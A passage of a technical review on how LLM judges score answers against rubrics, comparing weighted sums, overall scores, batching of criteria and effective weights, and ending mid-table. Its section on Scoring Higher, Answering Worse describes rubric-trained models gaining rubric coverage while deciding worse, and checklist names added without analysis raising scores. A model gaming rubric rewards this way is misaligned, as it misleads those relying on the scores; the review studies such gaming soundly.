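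Raising the weight of the safe dose from 1.0 to 1.2 would put D first, and so would keeping the weights and adding a veto on a wrong dose. The reason for a veto is that correct working is worth little if it leads to a harmful recommendation. Such an interaction between criteria is a second possible reason for the result. A judge that gives an overall score can take it into account, whereas a weighted sum gives the same credit for the working whatever the dose.

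An overall judge can also react to faults that no criterion mentions, such as burying the recommendation under pages of background.

The wording of the pitfalls may also have hurt the weighted sum. In this rubric the pitfall begins "Does not mention the risks", which is true of an answer that leaves the risks out. If a judge reads it literally and marks it as met, the omission raises the score. C then scores 0.68 and D 0.32. An overall judge that sees the word "Pitfall" is less likely to make this mistake.

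The experiment can't separate these causes, because the two procedures differed in all of these respects. It had no version with the same criteria and different weights, and none with a veto. The closest comparison is a test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, in which removing the importance labels raised the trained model's score from 37.2 to 38.8 percent. The labels did not measurably help, whether a judge or a formula had been using them, so it is unlikely that overall scoring did better because the judge was better at applying the stated importance.

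### Changing the weights and the combining rule separately

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes closer to separating the causes. In its medical experiment, training a 4B model on a weighted sum raised the model's coverage of the rubric but made it worse at deciding correctly for the patient. The researchers also trained versions in which they changed something other than the text of the criteria. The table shows both scores, averaged over three training runs.

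| Reward | Right decision | Rubric coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Replacing the weighted sum with an overall score gained 10.7 points on the first measure, while changing the weights gained nothing. Grouping the criteria produced most of the same gain, which suggests the weighted sum did worse because the criteria interact, rather than because the weights were badly chosen. But the researchers tried only one alternative set of weights, so a better set might still have helped. The overall score and the grouping also worked with an 8B model.

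The difference between the rules can be written as an incentive. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model meets criterion $i$. In a weighted sum, raising $p_i$ always pays in proportion to the criterion's own weight. If a group earns credit only when all its criteria hold, and the model meets them independently of one another, the payoff is

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{expected score}}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_g}{W} \prod_{j \in g,\; j \ne i} p_j$$

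where $W_g$ is the total weight of the group and $W$ that of the whole rubric. Take a group of three equally weighted criteria. If the model meets each of the other two 90 percent of the time, improving on the third pays $3 \times 0.9^2 = 2.43$ times as much as it would in a sum. If it meets the others only 10 percent of the time, improving on the third pays 0.03 times as much. A model therefore gains little from adding easy points to an answer that is wrong in other ways.

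A test on edited answers confirmed this before any training. Adding a checklist item's name to an answer, with no analysis of the item, raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points and lowered the grouped score by 0.3.

Overall scoring also beat the weighted sum in dialogue, but in science it recovered at most 3.2 points. The science criteria require complete derivations, and the researchers suggest that a judge has trouble checking many of these at once. If so, overall scoring is better for handling interactions but worse for checking difficult criteria.

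### RAND's comparison with expert grades

Both of those experiments judged a scoring method by the model it produced. Dev and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, compared scores directly with expert grades on four benchmarks:

- PERSUADE has 235 argumentative school essays, graded from 1 to 6.
- HarmBench has 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests. Three people judged whether the chatbot had complied, and their verdicts add up to a grade from 0 to 3.
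- BioTAQ has 48 answers to specialist biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 items.
- TwistDNA has 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA from a supplier, graded from 0 to 6.

Three of the five methods return one overall score. The first is called "single rubric", and the other two change its prompt. Metaprompting has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, while the other method uses a program called DSPy to search for better wording. The remaining two methods add up separate verdicts. Criteria decomposition, used on PERSUADE and HarmBench, split the rubric into weighted subcriteria. The list-of-items method, used on BioTAQ and TwistDNA, checked each item in its own call and counted the passes.

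The table shows the average distance from the expert grade as a percentage of the scale, first for overall scoring and then for separate verdicts. Lower is better.

| Judge | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 / 18.0 | 13.3 / 38.7 | 26.3 / 15.5 | 6.0 / 8.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 / 13.6 | 9.8 / 23.5 | 12.0 / 14.4 | 3.8 / 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 / 14.2 | 11.4 / 21.8 | 15.2 / 13.6 | 4.1 / 8.6 |
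| GPT-4o | 11.9 / 15.5 | 10.5 / 19.6 | 13.1 / 14.6 | 4.5 / 7.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 / 16.7 | 14.6 / 25.1 | 17.5 / 14.8 | 10.5 / 13.1 |

Overall scoring was closer to the experts in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The exceptions were the three smaller models on BioTAQ, where only Haiku's improvement clearly exceeded the uncertainty. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble with many criteria in one prompt. More elaborate prompts seldom helped. Metaprompting raised GPT-4.1's error on HarmBench from 9.8 to 43.6, and DSPy raised its error on TwistDNA from 3.8 to 18.8.

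The report's headline result is that the single-rubric method reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. The baselines were weaker models using the same kind of prompt, so this reduction is weak evidence about the method. The comparisons within each row of the table are more informative.

These results still don't show that adding up verdicts is worse in general. For criteria decomposition, o4-mini wrote new subcriteria, six for PERSUADE and nine for HarmBench, and an algorithm fitted their weights to 85 artificial examples. The experts had used neither the subcriteria nor the weights. Grading HarmBench also comes close to a single judgment of whether the chatbot complied. Dividing that judgment into nine parts probably gives partial points to replies that all three people would have graded 0, which would explain why the gap is largest on HarmBench.

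The other two benchmarks say nothing about unequal weights, since the list-of-items method counts every item the same.

### One criterion per call, or several

In three other studies, the judge always gave a verdict on each criterion, and the researchers varied how many criteria it assessed at once.

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, assembled 3,486 cases, each with an instruction, a chatbot's response and one criterion. Two judges assessed a sample of these, either one criterion per call or a whole checklist at once, with or without writing out their reasoning first. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the response meets and its accuracy on criteria the response does not meet, so guessing scores 50.

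| | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion per call, with reasoning | 77.4 | 82.2 |
| One criterion per call, no reasoning | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| Whole checklist, with reasoning | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Whole checklist, no reasoning | 61.0 | 63.4 |

Judges score 7 to 12 points higher when they assess each criterion in a separate call than when they assess the whole checklist at once, but the way Pan and colleagues built the benchmark inflates the gap. They first had four judges, including GPT-4.1, assess whole checklists, and kept only the criteria on which the judges disagreed, so at least one judge had already got each of these wrong with the whole-checklist method. The four judges then assessed those criteria one at a time, and whenever they all agreed, their verdict became the correct answer for the "easy" part of the benchmark. GPT-4.1 therefore helped set some of the answers it was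 later tested on, and it did so using separate calls.

On the "hard" part, the four judges still disagreed and two other models settled the answer. With reasoning, separate calls beat the whole checklist in one call there by only 4.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 5.2 for Qwen. For instructions that an app's developer sets for a whole conversation, the whole checklist was better with both judges, by 4.2 and 6.1 points.

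In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by having people label all 2,458 cases. Two groups worked independently, agreed on 90.4 percent of the labels and had their disagreements rechecked. About two thirds of the cases concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. The rest concern records of AI agents writing software, which average 49,400 tokens and contain every tool call, edit and failed attempt.

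Six judges evaluated a fifth of the data with different numbers of criteria per call. The table shows how many points of balanced accuracy four of them gained or lost compared with one criterion per call.

| Judge | Reports, 4 per call | Coding, 2 per call | Coding, 3 | Coding, 4 | Coding, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −25.6 | −31.3 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.9 | −8.9 | −27.8 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
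| GLM-5.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −19.3 | −23.0 | −35.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.8 | −1.9 | −11.5 | −15.7 | −25.8 |

On research reports, batching criteria changed accuracy by between −6.5 and +2.3 points across all judges and batch sizes. On coding records, every judge lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call. Peng and colleagues attribute this loss to the evidence being scattered through a long record, so the judge has to search the whole record for each criterion.

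The exact size of the coding losses is uncertain. A fifth of the coding data is about 170 criteria, of which only about 30 are unmet, and the score averages four categories. The smallest category, planning, probably has about three unmet criteria, so one changed verdict there can move the overall score by about 4 points. That may be why Kimi appears to do better with five criteria per call than with four, but it can hardly explain losses of 20 to 35 points in every row.

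Batching criteria may matter less for shorter texts, though the evidence is indirect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three low-priced LLM judges with two cheaper models that return only probabilities, using 5,003 human-labelled verdicts about essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and dialogues. The LLM judges were significantly more accurate than each cheaper model in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, whether they read the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time.

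### Which results concern weighting

The studies held different things fixed, so they differ in how relevant they are to the choice between weights in a prompt and weights in a formula.

| Comparison | What changed | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| *Rubrics as Rewards* | Combining rule, weights and criteria per call | A mixture |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Combining rule or weights, with the same criteria | Combining and weighting |
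| Dev and colleagues, PERSUADE and HarmBench | Criteria, weights and combining rule | A mixture |
| Dev and colleagues, BioTAQ and TwistDNA | One score or a count of separate checks | Checking and counting, with equal weights |
| Pan, Peng, and Rao and Callison-Burch | Criteria per call | Checking only |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the best evidence for letting a judge combine the criteria, but it attributes the benefit to how the judge handles interactions between criteria, not to better weights. *From Structure to Validity* applied different weights to one set of verdicts and found that the weights made little difference. None of these studies both put numerical weights in a judge's prompt and used code to apply the same weights to that judge's separate verdicts.

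Checking and weighting are not entirely independent, though, because mistakes reduce a criterion's influence on the final score. Suppose a judge recognises a met criterion with probability $a$ and an unmet one with probability $b$. Meeting the criterion then raises the expected verdict by $a - (1 - b)$ instead of 1. Since balanced accuracy $B$ is the average of $a$ and $b$, the criterion's average contribution to the sum is

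$$w(a + b - 1) = w(2B - 1)$$

A criterion judged with a balanced accuracy of 50 percent adds only noise to the score, whatever its weight. In the coding tests by Peng and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a balanced accuracy of 87.8 percent on planning criteria and 72.1 percent on tool use. The formula gives factors of 0.76 and 0.44, so with equal weights a planning criterion would move the average score 1.7 times as much as a tool-use criterion.

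The same thing can happen when every verdict is right. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines judges that give verdicts as probabilities, and finds that the gap between met and unmet differs across criteria. If a judge gives 0.95 for met and 0.05 for unmet on one criterion, but 0.7 and 0.4 on another, the first counts three times as much as the second under equal weights. Rounding each verdict to yes or no would remove that imbalance, but not the imbalance caused by wrong verdicts.

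## Whether judges give criteria the importance the prompt states

When the judge weighs the criteria itself, researchers can only estimate the weights from its verdicts. These estimates are called effective weights.

If the prompt states no weights, the effective weights show the judge's defaults. If the prompt names a few criteria, the effective weights can show whether naming a criterion gives it more influence. Testing whether the judge follows numerical weights requires a prompt that states them.

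### Estimating effective weights

Researchers first collect two kinds of verdict on the same answers, one for each criterion ($f_{ik}$ for answer $i$ and criterion $k$) and one overall ($o_i$). They then fit a regression, as designers do with human ratings:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k f_{ik} + \varepsilon_i$$

The effective weight $\beta_k$ is the average change in the overall verdict when the verdict on criterion $k$ rises by one point and the others stay the same. The error term $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the criteria leave unexplained. A statistic called R squared gives the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the fitted weights explain:

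$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

Here $\hat{o}_i$ is the verdict the weights predict and $\bar{o}$ is the average verdict. An R squared of 1 means the weights reproduce every verdict, and 0 means they predict the verdicts no better than the average does.

If the judge picks the better of two answers, A and B, the usual tool is logistic regression, which predicts a probability:

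$$\Pr(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_k w_k d_k)}}$$

The comparison $d_k$ is 1 if A has more of quality $k$, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither clearly does. If $b = 0$ and the only difference is that A has more of a quality with a weight of 0.7, A has a 67 percent chance of winning.

These weights describe a judge's behavior without showing how it reaches its judgments. A judge might reach an overall judgment first and then adjust its verdicts on the criteria to match. The regression would then fit very well even though the criteria had no effect on the overall judgment. Asking about each criterion in a separate call makes this less likely. Editing one quality of an answer and measuring how the overall score changes avoids the problem, as long as the edit doesn't change the other qualities.

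### When criteria overlap

Effective weights, like weights fitted to human ratings, are less certain when criteria overlap. If two criteria have a correlation of $r$, the uncertainty in each weight grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$. At a correlation of 0.93, the factor is 2.7, and a researcher needs about seven times as much data to get the same precision as with uncorrelated criteria.

A criterion's simple correlation with the overall score can be a misleading measure of its weight, even with unlimited data. Suppose a judge bases the overall score only on correctness, and style correlates at 0.95 with correctness because better models are better at both. Style will then correlate at 0.95 with the overall score, although its weight is zero.

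Judges can also create overlap between criteria. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research in which language models used their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the prompt's definition, and confused distinct qualities such as fluency and relevance.

A set of weights can be more dependable than any single weight in it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) kept the list of criteria fixed and changed the judge that scored them. Which criteria were predictive depended on the judge, but their combined predictive power hardly did. On mathematics, it varied by only 0.023 across six families of judges, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A weight fitted to one judge's verdicts therefore may not suit another judge, even if both make equally good predictions.

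### Five criteria and no stated priorities

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) tested what judges do when the prompt lists criteria without ranking them. The study used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions in which a judge compares each model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4. The prompt was changed so that the judge gave a preference on each of five criteria as well as overall. The table shows how closely the score on each criterion tracked the overall score, averaged over four judges: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

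| Criterion | Pearson correlation with the overall score | Standard deviation across judges |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Completeness | 0.963 | 0.040 |
| Correctness | 0.881 | 0.079 |
| Safety | 0.727 | 0.147 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 | 0.128 |

Feuer and colleagues expected a judge with no instructions about priorities to weight all five criteria equally, but conclude that judges favour style and completeness. One small model, whose answers they describe as verbose, didactic and blandly polite, ranked above a version of GPT-4.

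The figure for style is weaker evidence against the judges than it looks. These appear to be correlations between the average scores of whole models, since the rank correlation for style was exactly 1 with every judge, which is hardly possible across hundreds of separate answers. With so few data points and so much overlap between criteria, the table can't distinguish a judge that rewards style from one that rewards completeness in models that happen to have both. The low figure for conciseness is easier to interpret, because a criterion with a large positive weight would normally show a higher correlation, unless other qualities, such as the extra detail in longer answers, cancelled its effect.

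The study's second experiment tested the judge's reactions more directly. The researchers altered all the top-scoring model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again under the same instructions.

| Change to the answers | Share of the original score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording, without synonyms or unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as much as possible | 63% |
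| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

The researchers made the factual errors by hand, for example by changing "always" to "never". GPT-4o mini made the other changes and was told not to alter the facts.

A user who cares about accuracy would not want the judge to penalize a wrong fact so much less than a rude tone. But the two changes also differ in size, because the sarcasm affects the whole answer and the error affects one detail. The judge may also have missed many of the errors. A loss of 13 percent could mean that it detected every error but deducted little for each, or that it detected one in eight and gave those answers no credit. A higher weight on correctness would help in the first case but do little in the second.

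*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a different task. The study took 600 research ideas from conference papers and used a language model to write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the style, such as by adding grand claims, while others removed the substance or introduced a flaw in the logic. When a sound, plainly written idea was compared with a weak one written persuasively, judges scored the sound idea higher in only 55.4 percent of cases. Ties count as failures, so this result is slightly further from guessing than it seems.

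Ji and colleagues then trained a small program to identify the style of each text and warn the judge not to reward it. The judge became much better at recognising substance, and the sound idea won 89.9 percent of the time. It was still almost as sensitive to style as before, since the average change in score caused by style alone fell only from 0.566 to 0.501. The program had learned from examples with ideal style labels, so a fixed sentence in the prompt might not work as well.

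### How much of the verdict the criteria explain

In a follow-up, *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) ran the regression on individual verdicts. The judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale. The researchers fitted a plain weighted sum of the criterion scores and a more flexible formula that also included the square of each score and the product of each pair.

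| Judge | R squared, weighted sum | R squared, flexible formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QwQ 32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| QwQ 32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 |

A judge's verdicts on the criteria account for about three quarters of the variation in its overall verdicts when the judge is GPT-4o mini, but about a tenth when it is DeepSeek without reasoning. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't apply the rubric they are given.

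But the prompt contained no weights, only an instruction to think about how much each criterion should count "for this particular task and knowledge domain". A judge that followed this instruction would use different weights for a proof and a poem. A regression with one set of weights for all questions would leave that difference unexplained.

The effect can be large. Suppose a judge looks only at correctness on half of the questions and only at style on the other half, and the two criteria vary equally and have a correlation of $r$. The best single set of weights is one half each, and

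$$R^2 = \frac{1 + r}{2}$$

If the criteria are unrelated, R squared is 0.5, even though the judge follows a clear rule on every question. If their correlation is 0.93, R squared is 0.97. Feuer and colleagues report correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria. If those correlations hold for individual answers as well as averages, changing weights can explain very little of the unexplained variation, and the verdicts must contain a lot of noise or depend on qualities outside the rubric.

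Unreadable replies are another possible cause. Without reasoning, DeepSeek failed to give a readable verdict on 13 to 21 percent of the criteria, depending on the set of runs, and the software recorded these as ties. GPT-4o mini failed on 0.06 percent. Missing verdicts weaken the link between the criteria and the overall verdict, though they probably explain only part of the large gap between judges.

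The prompt encourages some of the overlap. Its definition of correctness includes following instructions about style and formatting, and it states that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. A better rubric would separate these criteria more clearly, and a better judge might too.

When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into a ranking of models, the weighted sum explained 99.8 percent of the variation. Averaging over 500 questions removes most of the random noise in individual verdicts, which helps reconcile the follow-up with the near-perfect correlation for style in 2024. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides real uncertainty. The figure is also so high partly because there are few models. If each model supplies one data point, the flexible formula has 21 coefficients for about a dozen points and can fit any ranking perfectly.

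Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, measure bias as the unexplained variation, $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$, which is 0.51 for GPT-4o mini and about 0.95 for the worst DeepSeek result. Their method then compresses the scores and adds random noise, so that a bias of the measured size is unlikely to change them by more than a chosen amount. This shows the uncertainty but doesn't correct the judge's priorities. Under this measure, a judge that sensibly adapts its weights to the question also counts as biased.

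### Shared observations and different priorities

*JudgeProfile*, published in September 2026 by researchers at Meta and three universities, is a much larger study of effective weights. It distinguishes which answer a judge finds clearer or more detailed (perception) from how much each of those qualities affects the judge's choice (prioritization).

The researchers collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and had 21 judges choose the better answer in each pair. The judges ranged in size from 0.8 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3). Each judge also compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as factual accuracy, warmth and verbosity. The researchers used a separate call for each attribute and showed each pair in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls in total. A comparison counted only if the judge chose the same answer in both orders.

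When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 percent of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9 percent when they chose the same winner. These figures exclude the two smallest judges, which picked the second answer about 80 percent of the time regardless of content. In one case, 8 judges preferred the first of two home workout plans and 11 preferred the second. All 19 agreed that the second plan was more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict found the first more insightful.

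The 85.9 percent depends heavily on the filter, so it does not by itself show that judges mostly see the same things and disagree about what matters. Where judges chose different winners, only 22 percent of the attribute comparisons had consistent verdicts from both judges. The filter removed doubtful cases from the attributes but not from the overall choices, which the judges made only once. When the researchers used a single reading of each attribute, agreement fell to 69.5 percent. In a matched comparison across all pairs, again with single readings, agreement was 76.5 percent for attributes and 76.7 percent for overall choices, so it was no longer higher for attributes.

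Agreement was also lowest on some of the attributes that matter most. These are the figures for all 21 judges when two of them chose different winners:

| Attribute | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Verbosity | 92.5% |
| Harmfulness | 91.5% |
| Strategy quality | 68.4% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 64.2% |

Many disputes over the winner may therefore be disputes over which answer is right. No choice of weights can settle those.

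However, judges' priorities do seem to affect the outcome. When two judges had consistent verdicts on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on every one, they still chose different winners 14.5 percent of the time. With at least 40 shared attributes, this fell to 7.5 percent. Some of the disagreement at the lower threshold may therefore come from attributes on which at least one judge had no consistent verdict, although the stricter rule also selects different, and perhaps easier, pairs.

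The fitted weights were also consistent for each judge but differed between judges. When the researchers fitted each judge's weights separately on two halves of the data, the reliability was 0.91 to 0.99. The average correlation between judges was only 0.61. It was 0.58 when the researchers fitted every judge's choices to the same majority verdicts on the attributes, so differences in how the judges perceived the attributes can't be the only cause. On those shared verdicts, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and the older Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

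Even highly reliable estimates may not show which of several overlapping attributes the judge responds to. The list includes verbosity, elaboration and level of detail, which often go together. The regression's penalty on large weights tends to divide influence among such attributes in a similar way each time, which can make the estimates stable.

Another check suggests that differences in weights have a modest effect. The formula matched 82.2 percent of a judge's choices when it used that judge's own attribute verdicts and weights. Substituting the weights of one judge, Qwen3.5 27B, lowered this to 79.9 percent, while substituting its attribute verdicts lowered it to 73.9 percent. The researchers caution that the two substitutions are not equally large, so the results don't measure the relative importance of weights and verdicts.

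### Changing the weights without changing the judge

If a judge assesses individual attributes well but weights them badly, code can combine its attribute verdicts with better weights. *JudgeProfile* fitted new weights to each dataset's reference labels, which record the preferred answer according to people, another AI system or a benchmark. It used three quarters of the data for fitting and the rest for testing. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48 to 71.97 percent, and all 21 judges improved.

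More than a quarter of that gain comes from one unusual dataset. In the pairs taken from RM-Bench, the correct answer is always plain and the wrong one is elaborately formatted, so a formula can learn to score plainer text higher. Agreement on those pairs rose by 29.4 points, and without them the average gain is 3.99 points.

Reweighting can also make a judge less accurate. On JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness, Kimi K3 agreed with the labels 93.5 percent of the time without reweighting and 80.5 percent with it. A weighted sum of separate comparisons may miss whatever let the model find the right answer when it considered the pair as a whole.

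The best weights also differ between datasets, so a judge could not have learned a single correct weight for verbosity in advance. Choosing the more verbose answer matches 79 percent of the labels in Nectar, a dataset of AI preferences, but only 27 percent in PPE Best-of-K.

The researchers compared reweighting with fine-tuning, which uses the same labels to change the model itself. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting was more accurate for all four judges tested. But with all the training data, fine-tuning was more accurate for three of them, perhaps because it can learn priorities that depend on the question.

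### Naming the criteria in the prompt

*JudgeProfile* also tested whether a prompt could achieve the same result. For each judge and dataset, it picked the six attributes with the largest weights in the fit to the labels, then either named them in a rubric or used code to weight the judge's separate verdicts on them. The table gives agreement with the labels on 11,765 test pairs.

| Judge | No rubric | Six attributes named in the prompt | Six attributes weighted by code |
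|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 63.79 | 66.83 | 68.58 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.74 | 68.14 | 70.94 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 70.79 | 73.33 | 73.26 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.91 | 68.07 | 70.69 |

Naming the attributes improved every judge by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Weighting them in code helped three of the four judges more. The two methods effectively tied for Qwen3.5 27B, differing by 0.07 points, or about eight pairs. That model was the most accurate of the four without a rubric, so stronger judges may benefit less from a formula, but four judges are too few to show a trend.

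This comparison of prompt weights with formula weights is unfair because the rubric contained no weights. The code used numbers fitted to thousands of labels, while the judge was given only six names and had to infer their relative importance. A fairer comparison would have put the fitted numbers in the prompt too.

The researchers also measured whether naming the attributes moved the judge's effective weights towards the target weights, which came from the full fit with 87 attributes. Their measure, weight alignment, is the cosine similarity between the two lists:

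$$\text{alignment} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_k w_k w_k^*}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (w_k^*)^2}}$$

Here $w_k$ is the judge's effective weight and $w_k^*$ is the target weight. The result is 100 if the two sets of weights are in the same proportions and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Judge | Alignment, no rubric | Alignment, six attributes named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 58.9 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 60.5 | 74.3 |
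| Qwen3.5 27B | 51.2 | 71.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 69.9 | 71.9 |

Alignment rose for three judges, and by a lot for two of them. For Qwen3.5 4B, it fell by 4.7 points while accuracy rose by 3.0. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a judge weights the criteria as intended.

Overlap between attributes helps explain how this can happen. If longer answers are always more detailed, a judge that rewards only length and a judge that rewards only detail choose the same winners, even though the alignment between their weights is zero. Similarly, the formula with six attributes was nearly as accurate as the full formula, although its alignment with the full set of weights was only 57 to 60 because it ignores the other 81 attributes.

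After the judges received the rubric, their original attribute verdicts also predicted their choices less accurately, by 2.6 to 3.5 points. The researchers take this as further evidence that a rubric gives no direct control over weights. The rubric may also have changed what the judges noticed, for example by making them check the facts more carefully, which the original verdicts would not reflect.

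### A test that varies the stated numbers

None of these experiments put numerical weights in a prompt and then changed them. The Databricks study used named tiers and did not change them. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar list changing the emphasis between criteria as one way to test a judge's stability, but they calculate their measure from the regression on unchanged prompts.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) is a good model for testing whether judges follow the stated importance of criteria, although it studied other changes. It kept 500 questions and their answers fixed and varied only the judge's set-up, such as its instructions, whether it reasoned before answering, and which model did the judging. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two verdicts. All but 4 of the 17,000 calls produced a readable verdict. Because the answers never changed,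 any difference in the verdicts had to come from the set-up or from random variation.

A test of stated weights could work in the same way, using answers in which the faults vary independently. Researchers could write eight versions of one good answer to each of 200 questions, covering every combination of three faults: a wrong fact, a missing key point and clumsy wording. Each fault would then appear equally often with and without the others. People should check that each edit changes only the intended quality, since cutting a key point can easily make an answer read better.

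The judge would score all 1,600 versions under five prompts that are identical except for the weights.

| Prompt | Correctness | Completeness | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | – | – | – |
| Equal | 33⅓% | 33⅓% | 33⅓% |
| Correctness first | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Completeness first | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Style first | 20% | 20% | 60% |

The same judge would also rate every version on each criterion in a separate call, without seeing any weights. For each prompt, a regression of the overall scores on these ratings gives the effective weights, and dividing each by their total gives its share, $\pi_k$. The response to the stated numbers is then

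$$\lambda_k = \frac{\pi_k(\text{stated } 60\%) - \pi_k(\text{stated } 20\%)}{0.6 - 0.2}$$

with the low figure averaged over the two prompts that state 20 percent. A value of 1 means that the judge follows the numbers exactly, and 0 means that it ignores them.

For example, suppose correctness has an effective share of 55 percent when the prompt states 60 and 45 percent when it states 20. Then $\lambda$ is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, so the judge makes only a quarter of the change requested. A researcher who tested only the first prompt would think the judge had followed it almost perfectly, because 55 percent is close to 60, and would miss that the judge gives correctness nearly as much weight when the prompt states only 20.

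The overall scores require 8,000 calls and the separate ratings 4,800. Repeating one of the prompts to measure how much the scores vary when nothing changes adds 1,600. The total is 14,400 calls, fewer than *Behind Aggregate Scores* used.

With the separate ratings, code could also apply the same weights to the same answers, which would provide the missing comparison between prompt weights and formula weights. People who had read the same weights could then choose between pairs of answers, and researchers could check whether the judge's overall scores or the formula's scores matched those choices more often. The human choices would need their own $\lambda$, since people may not follow percentages very closely either.

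A second regression could use the edits instead of the judge's ratings. Errors the judge misses would also lower the effect of correctness in this regression, so comparing the two would show whether to change the weights or find a judge that detects errors better.

Researchers could ask a judge to choose between a correct but clumsy answer and a wrong but polished one. The prompt would divide all the weight between correctness and style, and researchers would vary the weight on correctness from 10 to 90 percent to find where the judge's choice switches. If the judge's separate ratings of the two answers differ by the same amount on both criteria, a formula would switch from the polished answer to the correct one when the weight on correctness passes 50 percent. If the judge picks the correct answer even at 10 percent, its choice doesn't depend on the number in the prompt, though it may be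 the choice most users want.

With 200 such pairs, the test could detect a fairly small effect of the stated weight. Suppose that raising the stated weight of correctness from 20 to 80 percent moves 30 choices to the correct answer and 10 away from it. If the stated weight had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 0.2 percent of the time.

A weight of zero is the simplest to check because it needs no regression. If the prompt states that style counts for 0 percent, clumsy and polished versions of an answer should get the same score, apart from variation between repeated runs.

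## How wording, number scales and the choice of judge change the score

If judges follow a stated weight, expressing it in another form or switching to another judge model should not change its effect on the score. A formula always gives the same score for a given list of findings because it has no wording to interpret. The experiments closest to testing this in judges change parts of the prompt other than the stated weight, keep the prompt's meaning, and check whether the scores stay the same.

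Paraphrasing the rubric is the simplest change in wording. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) had a judge score answers using rubrics written by six automatic methods, and using paraphrases of those rubrics. Even for the best method, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged only 0.70. Some of that shortfall is noise, since a judge doesn't always repeat its score when nothing has changed.

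### Turning the scale upside down

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, measured the noise separately. They renumbered rating scales so that, for example, 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant "very poor", and left the criteria alone. A score $s^r$ on the reversed scale converts back to the usual direction with

$$\tilde{s} = (s_{\min} + s_{\max}) - s^r$$

so a 2 on a reversed five-point scale becomes a 4. A judge that goes by the descriptions should give the same converted score as before.

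Each judge scored every item twice with the normal scale and once with the reversed one. The effect of reversal is the difference between two rates of exact agreement:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

Here $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is how often the two normal runs gave the same score, and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is how often the first normal run matched the converted score. The table shows five of the seven judges on SummEval, the set of rated news summaries. The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

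| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score when reversed | Difference |
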